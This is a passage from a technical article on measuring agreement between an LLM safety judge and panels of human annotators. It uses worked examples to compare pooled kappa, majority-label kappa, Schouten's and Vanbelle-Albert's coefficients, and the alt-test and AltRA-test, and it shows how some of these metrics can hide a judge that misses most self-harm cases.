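For self-harm, the judge agrees with all five people on 10 responses and calls the other 40 safe. Each of those 40 has five votes for self-harm and one against, so there are 40 × 5 × 1 = 200 disagreeing pairs. The category has 250 votes from people and 10 from the judge, for a total of 260, or 4.33% of all 6,000 votes. For harassment, the judge sides with the majority on all 100 contested responses, which makes each vote four to two and gives 100 × 4 × 2 = 800 disagreeing pairs. Harassment has 400 votes, or 6.67%.

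self-harm: 1 − 200 / (30,000 × 0.0433 × 0.9567) = 1 − 200 / 1,244 = 0.839

harassment: 1 − 800 / (30,000 × 0.0667 × 0.9333) = 1 − 800 / 1,867 = 0.571

For "safe" there are 1,000 disagreeing pairs, the 200 and the 800 together, and kappa is 1 − 1,000 / 6,912 = 0.855.

| Category | Annotators only | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.870 | 0.855 |
| Violence | 1 | 1 |
| Hate | 1 | 1 |
| Self-harm | 1 | 0.839 |
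| Harassment | 0.468 | 0.571 |
| Aggregate | 0.891 | 0.879 |

Anyone who read only the right-hand column would investigate harassment instead of self-harm. Harassment has by far the lowest kappa, yet the judge matched the majority on every harassment response. The kappa for self-harm is above the usual threshold of 0.8, even though the judge missed four responses in five. The well-known scale by Landis and Koch would make matters worse, since it labels values from 0.81 upwards "almost perfect" and values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". Moons and Vandervieren point out that Landis and Koch based the scale on personal experience, without supporting evidence, and that it ignores the number of raters, which matters a great deal here.

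One reason is that most of the pairs don't include the judge. With m human annotators and one judge there are m(m + 1)/2 pairs, and the judge is in m of them, a share of 2/(m + 1). With five annotators, the share is a third. If the judge misses a self-harm response that all five annotators recognise, the five pairs that include the judge disagree but the ten pairs of annotators agree, so two thirds of the pairs on that response count as agreement on the category.

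A larger panel hides the judge even more. Take a judge that never uses the self-harm label, and people who all agree on the same 50 self-harm responses out of 1,000. The pooled category kappa then depends on the size of the panel:

| Annotators | Pairs that include the judge | Pooled kappa for self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.483 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.654 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.791 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.895 |

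For a rare category, the result is close to 1 − 1/m. With 123 raters per conversation, as in the DICES data, it would be 0.99. Adding raters makes a useless judge look nearly perfect on this statistic, although it normally makes a validation more trustworthy.

The other reason is that the formula uses only vote counts, so it makes no difference who cast which vote. Suppose the judge had recognised all 50 self-harm responses, and each of the five annotators had mistakenly called eight of them safe, a different eight for each annotator. There would again be 40 responses with five votes for self-harm and one for safe, so the pooled kappa would still be 0.839, although the judge would now be the only rater who made no mistakes. The human-only kappa would differ between the two cases, since it is 1 in the original example and 0.80 in this one.

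Ignoring the raters' identities made sense for the 1971 diagnoses. According to R Documentation's *Psychiatric diagnoses provided by different raters*, different sets of six raters diagnosed the 30 patients, so no column of the data belongs to a single rater. Fleiss wanted to know how far raters of that kind agree, and for that he didn't need to know who gave each diagnosis, but a developer testing one particular rater does.

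The other coefficients don't solve this. Gamer's function offers Conger's 1980 "exact" kappa, which estimates chance agreement from each rater's own label frequencies. For self-harm with the judge included, it is 0.839 again, because the observed agreement still averages over all 15 pairs. Krippendorff's alpha is also 0.839. Giving self-harm more weight in the aggregate doesn't help much either. Weighting it ten times as heavily as the other categories lowers the pooled aggregate only from 0.879 to 0.863, and no weight could bring the aggregate below 0.839.

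Subcategories can remove the judge from the comparison. Suppose annotators who tick self-harm then see boxes for suicide, self-injury and disordered eating. For such hierarchies, Moons and Vandervieren calculate agreement on a lower box only among the raters who could have ticked it. This is fair to people who never saw the box, but it also excludes a judge that missed self-harm. On the 40 responses the judge missed, only the five people would count, so agreement on "suicide" could be perfect even if the judge had missed every case of it.

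Pooled category kappas are still more informative than an aggregate. The alternative judge from earlier, which passed one in ten responses from each harm category as safe, again has nearly the same aggregate kappa as the judge that misses self-harm (0.884 and 0.879, pooled with the annotators). But their pooled kappas for self-harm are 0.982 and 0.839, so a developer comparing them on the same responses with the same panel would at least see which one does worse on self-harm.

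A developer with only one judge can compare the pooled kappas with the human-only ones. Adding the judge lowers kappa for self-harm from 1 to 0.839. It raises kappa for harassment from 0.468 to 0.571, because there the judge adds a vote to the majority. The drop is a warning, so anyone who reports pooled category kappas should print the human-only figures beside them. But a drop of 0.16 gives little indication that a judge misses 80% of a category, and the drop would be even smaller with a larger panel.

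To get a figure that reflects the size of the judge's errors, the developer has to leave out pairs of two human annotators. Minitab has an option for data with a "known standard", which calculates each rater's kappa against a fixed set of reference labels and averages the results. If the developer entered the judge's labels as the reference, the average would cover only the five judge–human pairs. A judge-panel kappa, which compares the judge with the panel as a group, also avoids counting agreement among the annotators as agreement with the judge.

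## Measuring the judge against the human panel

The usual way to compare a judge with a panel is to replace the annotators' votes on each response with one label, normally the majority's, and compute Cohen's kappa between that label and the judge's. In the running example, kappa is 0.93 for all categories together, which hides the missed self-harm. Computing kappa separately for each category works much better. The majority labels 50 of the 1,000 responses as self-harm and the judge labels only 10, and they agree on whether a response is self-harm in 960 cases. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.941, so kappa for self-harm is (0.96 − 0.941) / (1 − 0.941) = 0.32. For harassment, kappa is 1 because the judge agrees with the majority every time.

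The majority label does well on self-harm because all five annotators recognise it. It is less reliable for categories that divide the panel.

### What the majority label leaves out

Some votes produce no majority. If two annotators choose hate, two harassment and one safe, the developer has to break the tie or drop the response. Some researchers require more than a majority. Vanbelle and Albert criticised this approach in *Agreement Between an Isolated Rater and a Group of Raters* (2009), citing a medical study that discarded every patient on whom fewer than 80% of the raters agreed. In the running example, an 80% rule would discard all 100 contested responses. These are the only ones that anybody labelled harassment, so the validation would no longer cover that category.

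The rule for combining annotators' votes can greatly change the result. *Methodological insights into ChatGPT's screening performance in systematic reviews* combined the decisions of the same three general practitioners in three ways and compared each with a gold standard. Sensitivity was 90% with a rule designed to miss as little as possible, 62% with a majority vote, and 32% with a rule designed to avoid false alarms. In the invented example, if one vote is enough to label a response as harassment, the panel labels 100 responses as harassment and the judge's kappa for that category is 1. If the label requires all five votes and the response otherwise counts as safe, the panel labels none as harassment and the judge's kappa is 0.

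A majority label also treats a three-to-two vote the same as a five-to-zero vote. Suppose a different judge labeled 50 of the 100 contested responses harassment and the other 50 safe. Its kappa for harassment against the majority label would be 0.64, and two of the five annotators would have agreed with it on the 50 it labeled safe. Its kappa would still be 0.64 if all five annotators had chosen harassment on all 100, even though none of them would then have agreed with the judge on those 50.

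Developers often report a judge's agreement with the majority alongside the agreement between pairs of humans. A majority vote smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to match than any one person's labels. The invented judge matches the majority label on 96% of responses, but it matches a single annotator's label on an average of only 92%.

The difference can be enough to make a judge look better than the humans. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and an LLM judge chose the more persuasive of two arguments. The judge matched the human majority 72% of the time, while two humans matched each other only 56% of the time, and the paper describes the judge as substantially above the human baseline. But on average only 65% of the annotators sided with the majority. If the judge did equally well on close and lopsided votes, it would match a single annotator about 0.72 × 0.65 + 0.28 × 0.35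 = 57% of the time, hardly more than another human would. The paper also has a fairer comparison, which leaves out one annotator at a time. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) has the same problem, because it compares a judge's correlation with the mean score of 16 experts against the correlations between pairs of experts. Most of the experts would probably also correlate better with the mean of the others than with one colleague.

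*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that divided votes can make a judge look better than it is. In one of its datasets, MNLI, five people labelled whether one sentence follows from another. Over the whole set, alpha was 0.70 among the humans and 0.72 between the human majority and Claude Sonnet 3, an older model. On items where fewer than 80% of the annotators agreed, these figures were 0.04 and 0.37. On unanimous items, the model's alpha with the majority was only 0.83. The humans' alpha there is 1 by construction, so the gap of 0.17 exaggerates how much better another human would have done. Still, the model got a fair number of those items wrong. The invented judge is a more extreme case, since all 40 of its errors against the majority are on unanimous responses.

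### Comparing the judge with one annotator at a time

A developer can avoid the majority label by comparing the judge with each annotator separately, as *EUDAIMONIA* did. Its six annotators worked in three pairs, and each pair labelled a different set of 30 responses. The judge agreed with the human in 86.7% of 180 comparisons, and the two humans agreed with each other in 88.9% of 90. These figures are comparable because both measure agreement between two individual raters. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports kappas for its judges of 0.77 to 0.84 against the combined labels of five experts, and 0.66 to 0.88 against the experts individually.

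The simplest summary is the mean of the judge–annotator kappas. For self-harm in the running example, all five kappas are 0.32, so the mean is too. For harassment, the mean depends on who cast the dissenting votes. If the annotators took turns dissenting, so that each chose harassment on 60 of the 100 contested responses, every kappa is 0.73. If the same two people dissented every time, the judge has a kappa of 1 with the other three annotators and 0 with these two, who never used the label. The mean is then 0.60, although the vote on every response is the same. Here the five separate kappas are much more useful than their mean, because the developer can see from them that two people reject the category.

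Schouten's 1982 index doesn't depend on who dissented. It averages the observed agreement and the chance agreement separately over all judge–annotator pairs, then puts the two averages into the ordinary kappa formula. For harassment it is 0.73 in both cases. Bechger, Hemker and Maris (2001), in *About the Cluster Kappa Coefficient*, explain that the index is also a mean of the separate kappas, each weighted by its pair's 1 − pe. They adapted it for missing ratings by counting only the pairs in which both raters labelled the item, which is fair if the gaps are random.

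However, disagreement among the annotators limits how high Schouten's index can be. When they split three to two, the judge has to disagree with at least two of them. The 0.73 for harassment is therefore the highest score the judge could have got by choosing one label for each response, but a developer who saw only that figure might think the judge was moderately bad.

Williams's 1976 index tests whether an outside rater agrees with the members of a group as often as they agree with each other. It divides the average agreement between the outsider and each member by the average agreement between members, so a value near 1 means the two are about equal. For *EUDAIMONIA*, the ratio is 0.867 / 0.889 = 0.98.

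As Vanbelle and Albert point out, Williams's index doesn't correct for chance and doesn't measure how well the judge and the group agree. A ratio of 1 could mean that everyone agrees 95% of the time or 55% of the time. In the running example, the judge agrees with each annotator about self-harm on 96% of responses and the annotators agree with each other on 100%, so the index is 0.96. For harassment it is 0.96 / 0.94 = 1.02. The missing correction makes the index nearly useless for rare harms, since a judge that never used the self-harm label would still score 0.95.

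### Vanbelle and Albert's coefficient

Vanbelle and Albert keep the whole distribution of votes, as Schouten does, but change what counts as perfect agreement. Their coefficient is

judge-panel kappa = (po − pe) / (pm − pe)

For one category against all the others, let pi be the share of the panel that put response i in the category, and let yi be 1 if the judge put it there and 0 if not. Let p and y be the averages of these over all responses. Then

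po = average of [pi × yi + (1 − pi) × (1 − yi)]

pe = p × y + (1 − p) × (1 − y)

pm = average of the larger of pi and 1 − pi

Here po is the average share of annotators who agree with the judge, and pe is the share expected by chance. The new term, pm, is the highest agreement a single rater could reach with this panel. When the annotators split three to two on a response, no rater can agree with more than 60% of them, so that response contributes 0.6 to pm. With one annotator, pm is always 1 and the formula reduces to Cohen's kappa.

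For self-harm, the annotators are unanimous on every response, so pm is 1. The judge disagrees with all of them on 40 responses, which makes po 0.96. Chance agreement is 0.941, and the coefficient is (0.96 − 0.941) / (1 − 0.941) = 0.32.

For harassment, the judge agrees with three in five annotators on the 100 contested responses and with all of them on the other 900. That makes po (900 + 100 × 0.6) / 1,000 = 0.96, and pm is also 0.96 because no other label would have matched more annotators. The annotators cast 6% of their votes for harassment and the judge labels 10% of responses as harassment, so pe is 0.06 × 0.10 + 0.94 × 0.90 = 0.852. The coefficient is 0.108 / 0.108 = 1. Setting pm to 1 gives Schouten's index, 0.108 / 0.148 = 0.73.

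| Category | po | pe | pm | Vanbelle and Albert | Schouten | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.920 | 0.539 | 0.960 | 0.905 | 0.826 | 0.915 |
| Violence | 1 | 0.745 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate | 1 | 0.820 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-harm | 0.960 | 0.941 | 1 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| Harassment | 0.960 | 0.852 | 0.960 | 1 | 0.730 | 1 |
| All categories | 0.920 | 0.449 | 0.960 | 0.922 | 0.855 | 0.930 |

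All three methods give self-harm by far the lowest score, whereas the pooled category kappas are lowest for harassment. None of the three methods counts agreement between humans, so a judge that never used the self-harm label would score 0 for self-harm on all of them, regardless of panel size.

The judge-panel kappa, unlike the pooled kappa, also depends on who made the mistakes. It would be 1 if the judge had recognised all 50 self-harm responses and each annotator had missed a different eight.

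Like the kappas for other categories, the self-harm kappa of 0.32 doesn't show whether the judge missed harmful responses or flagged harmless ones. A judge that caught all 50 self-harm responses but flagged 165 harmless ones would also score 0.32.

To get the overall figure, Vanbelle and Albert add up the numerators for the separate categories and divide by the sum of the denominators:

(0.3808 + 0.255 + 0.18 + 0.019 + 0.108) / (0.4208 + 0.255 + 0.18 + 0.059 + 0.108) = 0.9428 / 1.0228 = 0.92

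The overall figure is an average of the category figures, weighted by pm − pe. "Safe" has 41% of the weight and self-harm 6%, so the overall figure hides the problem about as much as any other aggregate. The judge made this worse by using the self-harm label too rarely, which reduced the weight of the category it was getting wrong. If it had used the label for 5% of responses, as the annotators did, pm − pe for self-harm would have been 0.095 instead of 0.059. Even if it had never used the label, the overall figure would have been 0.90.

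Developers who want to use existing software should check which coefficient it computes. The R function *kappam_vanbelle* (2025) implements a related measure for two groups of raters, from *Agreement Between Two Independent Groups of Raters* (Vanbelle and Albert, 2009). If the judge is entered as a group of one, the result would be Schouten's index, because pm in the two-group formula is 1 whenever either group has a single member. A developer who expected the other coefficient would get 0.73 for harassment instead of 1.

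### Syphilis specimens and medical students

Vanbelle and Albert tried their coefficient on two sets of medical data. The first came from a College of American Pathologists programme that tested laboratories' competence. Three reference laboratories and one participating laboratory each classified 28 syphilis specimens as non-reactive, borderline or reactive. The reference laboratories disagreed among themselves on seven specimens.

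The answers are ordered, so the main analysis used a weighted version that penalises confusing "non-reactive" with "reactive" more than confusing either with "borderline". The participant scored 0.79, compared with 0.76 against the majority label and 0.73 on Schouten's index. The majority method had to drop two specimens because the three reference laboratories each gave a different answer. All three scores have standard errors of 0.06 or 0.07, so the example illustrates the calculation but gives little reason to prefer one method over the others.

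Harm categories have no such order, so the unweighted figures are more relevant to a safety judge. *Agreement between raters and groups of raters* (Vanbelle, 2009) reports 0.55 for the new coefficient, 0.42 for the majority label and 0.46 for Schouten's index. The raw data in the thesis show why the majority figure is so much lower. On all seven disputed specimens, the participant agreed with the same reference laboratory and with neither of the other two. The majority method counts five of these answers as errors and drops the other two, while the new coefficient gives the participant credit each time for agreeing with a third of the panel.

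The coefficient calculated from the raw data for each category is 0.90 for "reactive", 0.44 for "non-reactive" and only 0.04 for "borderline". The participant called eight specimens "borderline" that most or all of the reference laboratories called "non-reactive". It also called two specimens "reactive" that most of the reference laboratories considered "borderline". The participant therefore used the middle category quite differently from the experts, which the overall weighted figure of 0.79 does not show.

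The two specimens with three different answers complicate the category scores. Vanbelle describes an imaginary laboratory that always gives the panel's most common answer and chooses "borderline" for these two. It scores 1 overall, compared with 0.94 on Schouten's index. Yet it scores 0.825 for "borderline" alone, because two of the three reference laboratories did *not* choose "borderline" for those specimens, so the best answer to the yes/no question "is this borderline?" was no. When a response has no majority, the category denominators also don't add up exactly to the overall one. For the real participant, combining the three categories gives 0.54 instead of 0.55.

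A safety judge that gives one label per response would have the same problem if the annotators split between, say, hate, harassment and safe. Asking the judge and the annotators a separate yes/no question about each category avoids this, because each question has only two possible answers.

The second test concerned 39 medical students in general practice. They answered 34 questions about deliberately unclear clinical cases, on a five-point scale, and Vanbelle and Albert compared each student with a panel of 11 experts. The experts agreed poorly with each other, with an intraclass correlation (a close relative of the human-only kappa) of 0.22. The results for the students depended heavily on the method:

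| Method | Questions dropped | Mean score | Range | Rank of student 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanbelle and Albert | 0 | 0.61 | 0.37–0.84 | 16th |
| Schouten | 0 | 0.44 | 0.26–0.58 | 9th |
| Most common answer | 2 | 0.49 | 0.19–0.72 | 10th |
| Answer with at least 50% of the experts | 12 | 0.66 | 0.23–0.82 | 20th |

The university needed the ranking to select the best students, so the difference between 9th and 20th place could have mattered to student 39. A developer choosing among candidate judges faces the same risk when the panel is divided. The test is evidence that dropping questions and collapsing votes can change who ranks higher, but it doesn't show which ranking was right, because there was no independent measure of the students' ability.

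*Measuring Intergroup Agreement and Disagreement* (Panda, Paranjpe and Gore, 2018) compared eight measures on invented ratings of 20 subjects by two groups of three coders. Agreement between the groups' most common ratings had the largest standard error. One small invented data set is limited evidence, but the result is plausible because, with three coders, a single changed vote can flip the majority label but changes a vote share by only a third.

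### Bare majorities and small denominators

The coefficient can be too lenient when the panel is divided. In the running example, the judge gets a perfect score for harassment although two annotators in five disagree with each of its harassment labels. It would score the same with a panel of 101 people who split 51 to 50 each time. Vanbelle accepts that an outside rater can agree with the panel better than some of its members do, and admits that this may sound contradictory when the panel is supposed to be the gold standard.

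A judge can get a perfect score and still report the wrong amount of harassment. The annotators gave the category 6% of their votes, but the judge applied it to 10% of responses. If the judge had labeled only 60 of the 100 contested responses harassment and the other 40 safe, its rate would have matched the panel's 6%, but its coefficient would have fallen from 1 to 0.89. A judge that turns every bare majority into a definite verdict therefore scores higher than one that matches the panel's average rate.

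In the theory behind the coefficient, Vanbelle and Albert define perfect agreement as a correlation of 1 between the panel and the outside rater *and* equal average rates for the category. The original judge meets only the first condition for harassment. It still gets a coefficient of 1 because the formula for pm uses only the largest bloc of votes on each response, not the overall rates.

Whether this is a fault depends on how the judge is used. A filter has to allow or block each response, and following the majority is a sensible way to decide. A benchmark that publishes how often a chatbot harasses people also needs the rate to be right. In either case, printing Schouten's index beside the coefficient is an easy safeguard. From a pair such as 1 and 0.73, readers can see that the judge did as well as the panel allowed and that the panel was divided. For self-harm both figures are 0.32,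 so disagreement among the annotators can't explain the judge's low score.

The other weakness is that the denominator, pm − pe, can become tiny when a category is rare and the annotators who see it are in the minority. Suppose that on ten of the 1,000 responses, two annotators chose a sixth category, privacy violations, and three chose safe, and that nobody used this category anywhere else. Its share of the votes is 0.4%, and pm is 0.996. If the judge never uses the label, po and pe are also 0.996, and the coefficient is 0 divided by 0.

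If the judge flags just one of the ten, pe falls to 0.9950 and the coefficient is 0.0008 / 0.0010, or about 0.80. The coefficient is the same for any number of flags from one to ten, because the numerator and denominator grow in proportion, even though a judge that flags all ten sides with the minority every time. If the judge flags one of the ten and also one response that all five annotators consider harmless, that single false alarm halves the coefficient to 0.40.

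A coefficient of 0.80 would pass the usual bar, but here it is almost no evidence of how well the judge handles privacy. Developers should therefore report pm − pe, or at least the vote counts, for every category. Where the denominator is close to 0, it is better to read the ten disputed responses than to interpret the coefficient.

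## Testing whether the judge could replace an annotator

A judge-panel kappa of 0.32 is plainly bad, but a kappa of 0.65 for harassment is harder to interpret. Whether it is good enough depends on how well another person would have agreed with the panel, which a fixed threshold can't take into account. A replacement test therefore uses the annotators as the standard. The developer puts the judge in an annotator's place and checks whether agreement falls by more than a margin chosen in advance. A small fall is usually acceptable because the judge is much cheaper than a person.

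*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automatic scoring of students' answers, uses the simplest version of the test, which has no margin. It replaces a human rater's scores with a model's and recomputes Krippendorff's alpha. If alpha doesn't fall, the model counts as an acceptable substitute. But a small change in alpha can be due to chance, so a developer who wants a yes or no answer also needs a significance test.

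### The alt-test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) introduced the alternative annotator test, or alt-test, in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The developer sets one annotator aside and then, for each response, finds the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the judge and the share who agree with the excluded annotator. Whichever of the judge and the excluded annotator has the higher share scores a point, and both score if they tie.

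Each side's advantage probability is its average number of points per response. A t-test checks whether the judge's advantage probability is significantly higher than the annotator's minus a margin, ε. If it is, the judge wins against that annotator. The developer repeats this for every annotator, correcting for multiple tests, and the judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

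The margin, ε, represents the time and money that the judge saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Experts get the largest margin because they cost the most, so a judge of self-harm would pass more easily against clinicians than against crowdworkers who cast the same votes. Calderon and colleagues also say that the choice of ε can reflect how serious mistakes would be, which would be a reason to use a smaller ε for a serious harm.

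The judge in the running example passes easily. Suppose the dissents on the 100 contested responses were spread evenly across the five annotators, so that each annotator called 40 of them safe. Compared with any one annotator, the judge ties on 920 responses, does worse on the 40 self-harm responses it missed, and does better on the 40 contested harassment responses where that annotator was in the minority. The judge and the annotator each have an advantage probability of 0.96. The gap is 0 because the judge's self-harm misses cancel out its advantage on harassment. That is well inside even the smallest suggested margin, and with 1,000 responses the judge wins against all five annotators.

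Running the test on self-harm alone doesn't help. The judge now ties on 960 responses and loses on 40, so its advantage probability is 0.96 against the annotator's 1. The gap of 0.04 is still within the margin, ε = 0.1. A judge that never used the self-harm label would have a gap of 0.05 and pass too. In general, a judge can ignore any category that is clearly rarer than ε and still pass.

Calderon and colleagues recognise this problem. One of their datasets has human ratings of how factually consistent summaries are with the original articles, and 89% of the ratings are 5 out of 5. The model Mistral-v3 gave a 5 to 97% of the summaries and won against every annotator, although its scores correlated with theirs at only 0.10. To correct for this, they weight each response by the inverse of how common its majority label is. For self-harm in the running example, the 50 positive responses then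 count as much in total as the 950 negative ones. The judge's advantage probability becomes 0.6, the average of 0.2 and 1, and the judge fails the test by a wide margin. This weighted version is the better choice for running the alt-test on separate harm categories.

Calderon and colleagues tested rubric questions separately, though not individual label categories, and the results varied a lot. In one dataset, experts answered ten questions about replies to queer teenagers seeking support. GPT-4o won against 75% of the experts over all the questions together, but passed on only three of the ten when each was tested alone. It won against 25% of the experts on whether the advice was safe, while Mistral-v3, which failed overall, won against 75%.

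Some of GPT-4o's failures may be due to sample size. Each question had only 88 items, and on the safety question its advantage probability was fairly high, at 0.87. With few items per annotator, the t-tests can rarely detect a win. *STATe-of-Thoughts*, in which 288 annotators each rated ten pairs of arguments, dropped the winning rate as uninformative and reported the average advantage probability instead.

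### The AltRA-test

The AltRA-test, which Omar and colleagues published in November 2026, compares a panel of humans with a panel in which the judge has replaced one of them. Because it doesn't compare the judge with particular people, it works even when different annotators labelled different responses.

The developer first draws a random sample of responses with replacement, as many as there are in the dataset. For each response in the sample, the developer draws k of its human labels, normally three, to form a human panel, then makes a mixed panel by replacing one of these labels at random with the judge's. The developer computes Krippendorff's alpha for the human panels and for the mixed ones. The change in alpha from the human panels to the mixed ones is the effect of substituting the judge for an annotator.

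The developer then adds the margin to this change:

margin = c × (kc / k) × (1 − human alpha)

The default for c is 0.1, and kc, the panel size at which Omar and colleagues calibrated c, is also 3. Disagreement can therefore rise by at most 10% with panels of three and 6% with panels of five, because one replacement has less effect on a larger panel. The developer repeats the procedure several hundred times (300 in the paper's main experiments), and the judge passes if the 5th percentile of the adjusted changes is above 0.

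This test is one-sided, so a judge that raises agreement can pass. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that also replaces each annotator in turn with the judge and compares alpha, but it requires the two panels to be equivalent. A judge therefore fails if it makes the panel either much more consistent or less consistent. The equivalence test suits a researcher who wants to imitate the variety of human opinion, but the one-sided test is better for a safety developer, who usually wants the label that people share.

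Omar and colleagues checked the AltRA-test in simulations where they knew the correct labels. With 200 items, it passed 98% of simulated judges that were more accurate than the annotators and about 1% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it passed 88% of the more accurate ones. They also had correct labels for one real dataset, of images. On that dataset, the test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

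They then tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, which had the model reason before answering, 71 of the 201 judge–dataset pairs passed. With each judge's best prompt, 95 passed. Results depended heavily on the dataset. Every judge passed at rating restaurant reviews, and none passed at rating how lonely the writer of a text was, where alpha among the human annotators was 0.90.

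One of the datasets was DICES-350, the collection of safety conversations with 123 ratings each. On this dataset, four of the 11 text models passed the AltRA-test with their best prompts, and nine passed the alt-test with an ε of 0.1. A developer could therefore reach a different conclusion about the same safety judge by choosing a different test, and there are no correct labels to show which conclusion is right.

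Human alpha on DICES-350 was 0.20, the lowest at which Omar and colleagues recommend using their test. The test's margin grows as human agreement falls, so a useless judge can pass if people barely agree. In the simulations, a judge that chose labels at random never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but passed 62% to 92% of the time when alpha was below 0.05. A developer testing harm categories should first check the human-only category kappa and leave out any category where it is below 0.2.

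### Self-harm and harassment in the running example

Omar and colleagues tested whole tasks and, on DICES-350, separate groups of annotators, but not single label categories. To test a single category, the developer merges all the other labels into one and then does the same calculation as for a whole task. The figures below are the population values that the test's estimates would approach with unlimited data, for k = 3 and a 10% margin.

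A mixed panel has two people and the judge, so one of its three pairs is two people and the other two include the judge. Over all categories, two annotators disagree on 6% of responses on average, and the judge disagrees with an annotator on 8%. Observed disagreement in the mixed panel is therefore (0.06 + 2 × 0.08) / 3 = 0.0733. The panel's pooled label frequencies give a chance disagreement of 0.5512, so alpha is 1 − 0.0733 / 0.5512 = 0.867. This is 0.024 below the human alpha of 0.891. The judge fails the test because the allowed fall is 0.1 × (1 − 0.891) = 0.011.

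That verdict is right, and the same calculation for self-harm shows why. The annotators never disagree about self-harm, and the judge disagrees with each of them on 4% of responses, so observed disagreement is (0 + 2 × 0.04) / 3 = 0.0267. The category's share of the mixed panel's labels is (2 × 0.05 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.0367, which makes chance disagreement 2 × 0.0367 × 0.9633 = 0.0706. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.0267 / 0.0706 = 0.62, down from 1 for the annotators alone.

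| Category | Human alpha | With the judge | Change | Fall allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.870 | 0.841 | −0.029 | 0.013 |
| Violence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 1 | 0.623 | −0.377 | 0 |
| Harassment | 0.468 | 0.657 | +0.189 | 0.053 |
| All categories | 0.891 | 0.867 | −0.024 | 0.011 |

The changes show the problem much more clearly than the pooled category kappas did. Self-harm falls by far the most. Harassment improves because the judge always matches the majority, which a randomly chosen annotator often doesn't. The row for "safe" also gives the result for the plain safe/unsafe decision. The judge fails there too, but by so little that a developer might not suspect it misses most cases of one harm.

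The size of the fall depends on the size of the panel, as it did for the pooled kappas. With k = 5, alpha for self-harm would fall by 0.20 instead of 0.38. Developers who publish these changes should therefore state k. The judge-panel kappa for self-harm would be 0.32 with any number of unanimous annotators, so it is easier to compare across studies.

### Unanimous panels and divided panels

The verdicts are less useful than the changes. When the annotators are unanimous about a category, human disagreement and the margin are both 0. A judge that missed one self-harm response in 50 would fail, just as this one does after missing 40. Some strictness makes sense here, since none of the annotators missed any. But a developer has to distinguish a judge that needs one more example in its prompt from one that can't recognise self-harm.

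A judge that agrees with every annotator on every response can't pass the test. This happens for violence and hate, where each of the adjusted changes is exactly 0, but the rule requires the 5th percentile to be above 0. The proof that the AltRA-test accepts good judges when there is enough data assumes some variation between responses, which is missing here. Applied literally to the five labels in the running example, the test passes the judge only on harassment, the one harm that the annotators disagree about.

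The margin can be very wide for categories on which the annotators are divided. Suppose the judge had labelled only 33 of the 100 contested responses harassment and the other 67 safe. Alpha for harassment would fall by 0.042, less than the 0.053 allowed, so with enough data the judge would pass. Yet it would have missed two thirds of the responses that the majority labelled harassment, and found little more than half as much harassment as the average annotator did. Omar and colleagues scale the margin this way so that one test can serve both objective and subjective tasks. Within a single taxonomy, however, the judge has to be flawless on some harms and can be quite poor on others, depending on how much the annotators disagreed rather than how serious the harm is.

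For harm categories, it is probably better to fix the margin in advance, based on how many misses would be acceptable. With a fixed margin of 0.05, the judge in the running example could miss six of the 50 self-harm responses and still pass (a fall of 0.044), but not seven (0.051), before any allowance for sampling error. It would also pass in the violence and hate categories. A developer could set a smaller margin for self-harm than for harassment and publish both before collecting any labels.

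### A hundred items, five cases

Even with a fixed margin, the 100 or so items that are often enough for a whole task may be too few for one category. A test of one category always has just two labels, which was the hardest case in the simulations by Omar and colleagues. With 200 items, the test passed 82% of the better judges when there were two labels and at least 98% when there were four or more.

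A random sample of 100 responses contains only about five self-harm responses. Missing one of them lowers alpha by 0.07, so with a margin of 0.05, a judge would pass only if it caught all five. A judge that misses 20% of self-harm responses would still catch all five, and so pass, about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

With a rarer harm, the calculation can fail. If only one of the 100 responses belongs to the category, about 37% of the resamples will not include it. Nobody uses the label in those resamples, so chance disagreement is 0 and alpha is undefined. The proof also excludes this case, because it assumes that chance disagreement stays above 0. A developer who runs the test by category therefore needs to oversample rare harms, and also has to correct for testing many categories at once. For judges that work in several domains, Calderon and colleagues similarly advise testing each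 domain separately, correcting across all the tests and reporting how many the judge passed.

Passing either test gives only limited support for using the judge's label alone, as benchmarks often do, because both tests compare the judge with one annotator among several. If each of five people misses a different 10% of self-harm responses, a majority vote corrects every miss. A judge that misses 10% would be about as good as any one of them, but its misses would go uncorrected.

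## Rare harm categories and uncertain estimates

Self-harm makes up 5% of the responses in the running example, but many harms are rarer. In the traffic that Berlin and Swanda sampled, fewer than 1% of conversations contained harassment. When a category is this rare, kappa can be low even if the judge identifies the harm well, and the developer has few cases on which to base any estimate.

### One judge at three prevalences

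Suppose a judge catches 90% of the responses that belong to a category (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 98% of the others unflagged (its specificity). On 1,000 responses, its results depend on how common the category is:

| Prevalence | Found | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are correct | po | pe | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 10 | 98% | 0.940 | 0.500 | 0.88 |
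| 5% | 45 | 5 | 19 | 70% | 0.976 | 0.892 | 0.78 |
| 1% | 9 | 1 | 20 | 31% | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.46 |

The judge detects the category equally well in all three rows, and observed agreement rises as the category becomes rarer. But kappa falls because there are fewer real cases to find and more harmless responses to flag by mistake.

Developers therefore can't use kappa to rank categories that differ in prevalence. A judge that catches 80% of a category and wrongly flags 10% of everything else has a kappa of 0.70 at 50% prevalence. Both rates are worse than the first judge's, but the kappa is higher than the first judge's at 1% prevalence. A developer who sorted the categories by kappa could rewrite the definition that the judge already followed better.

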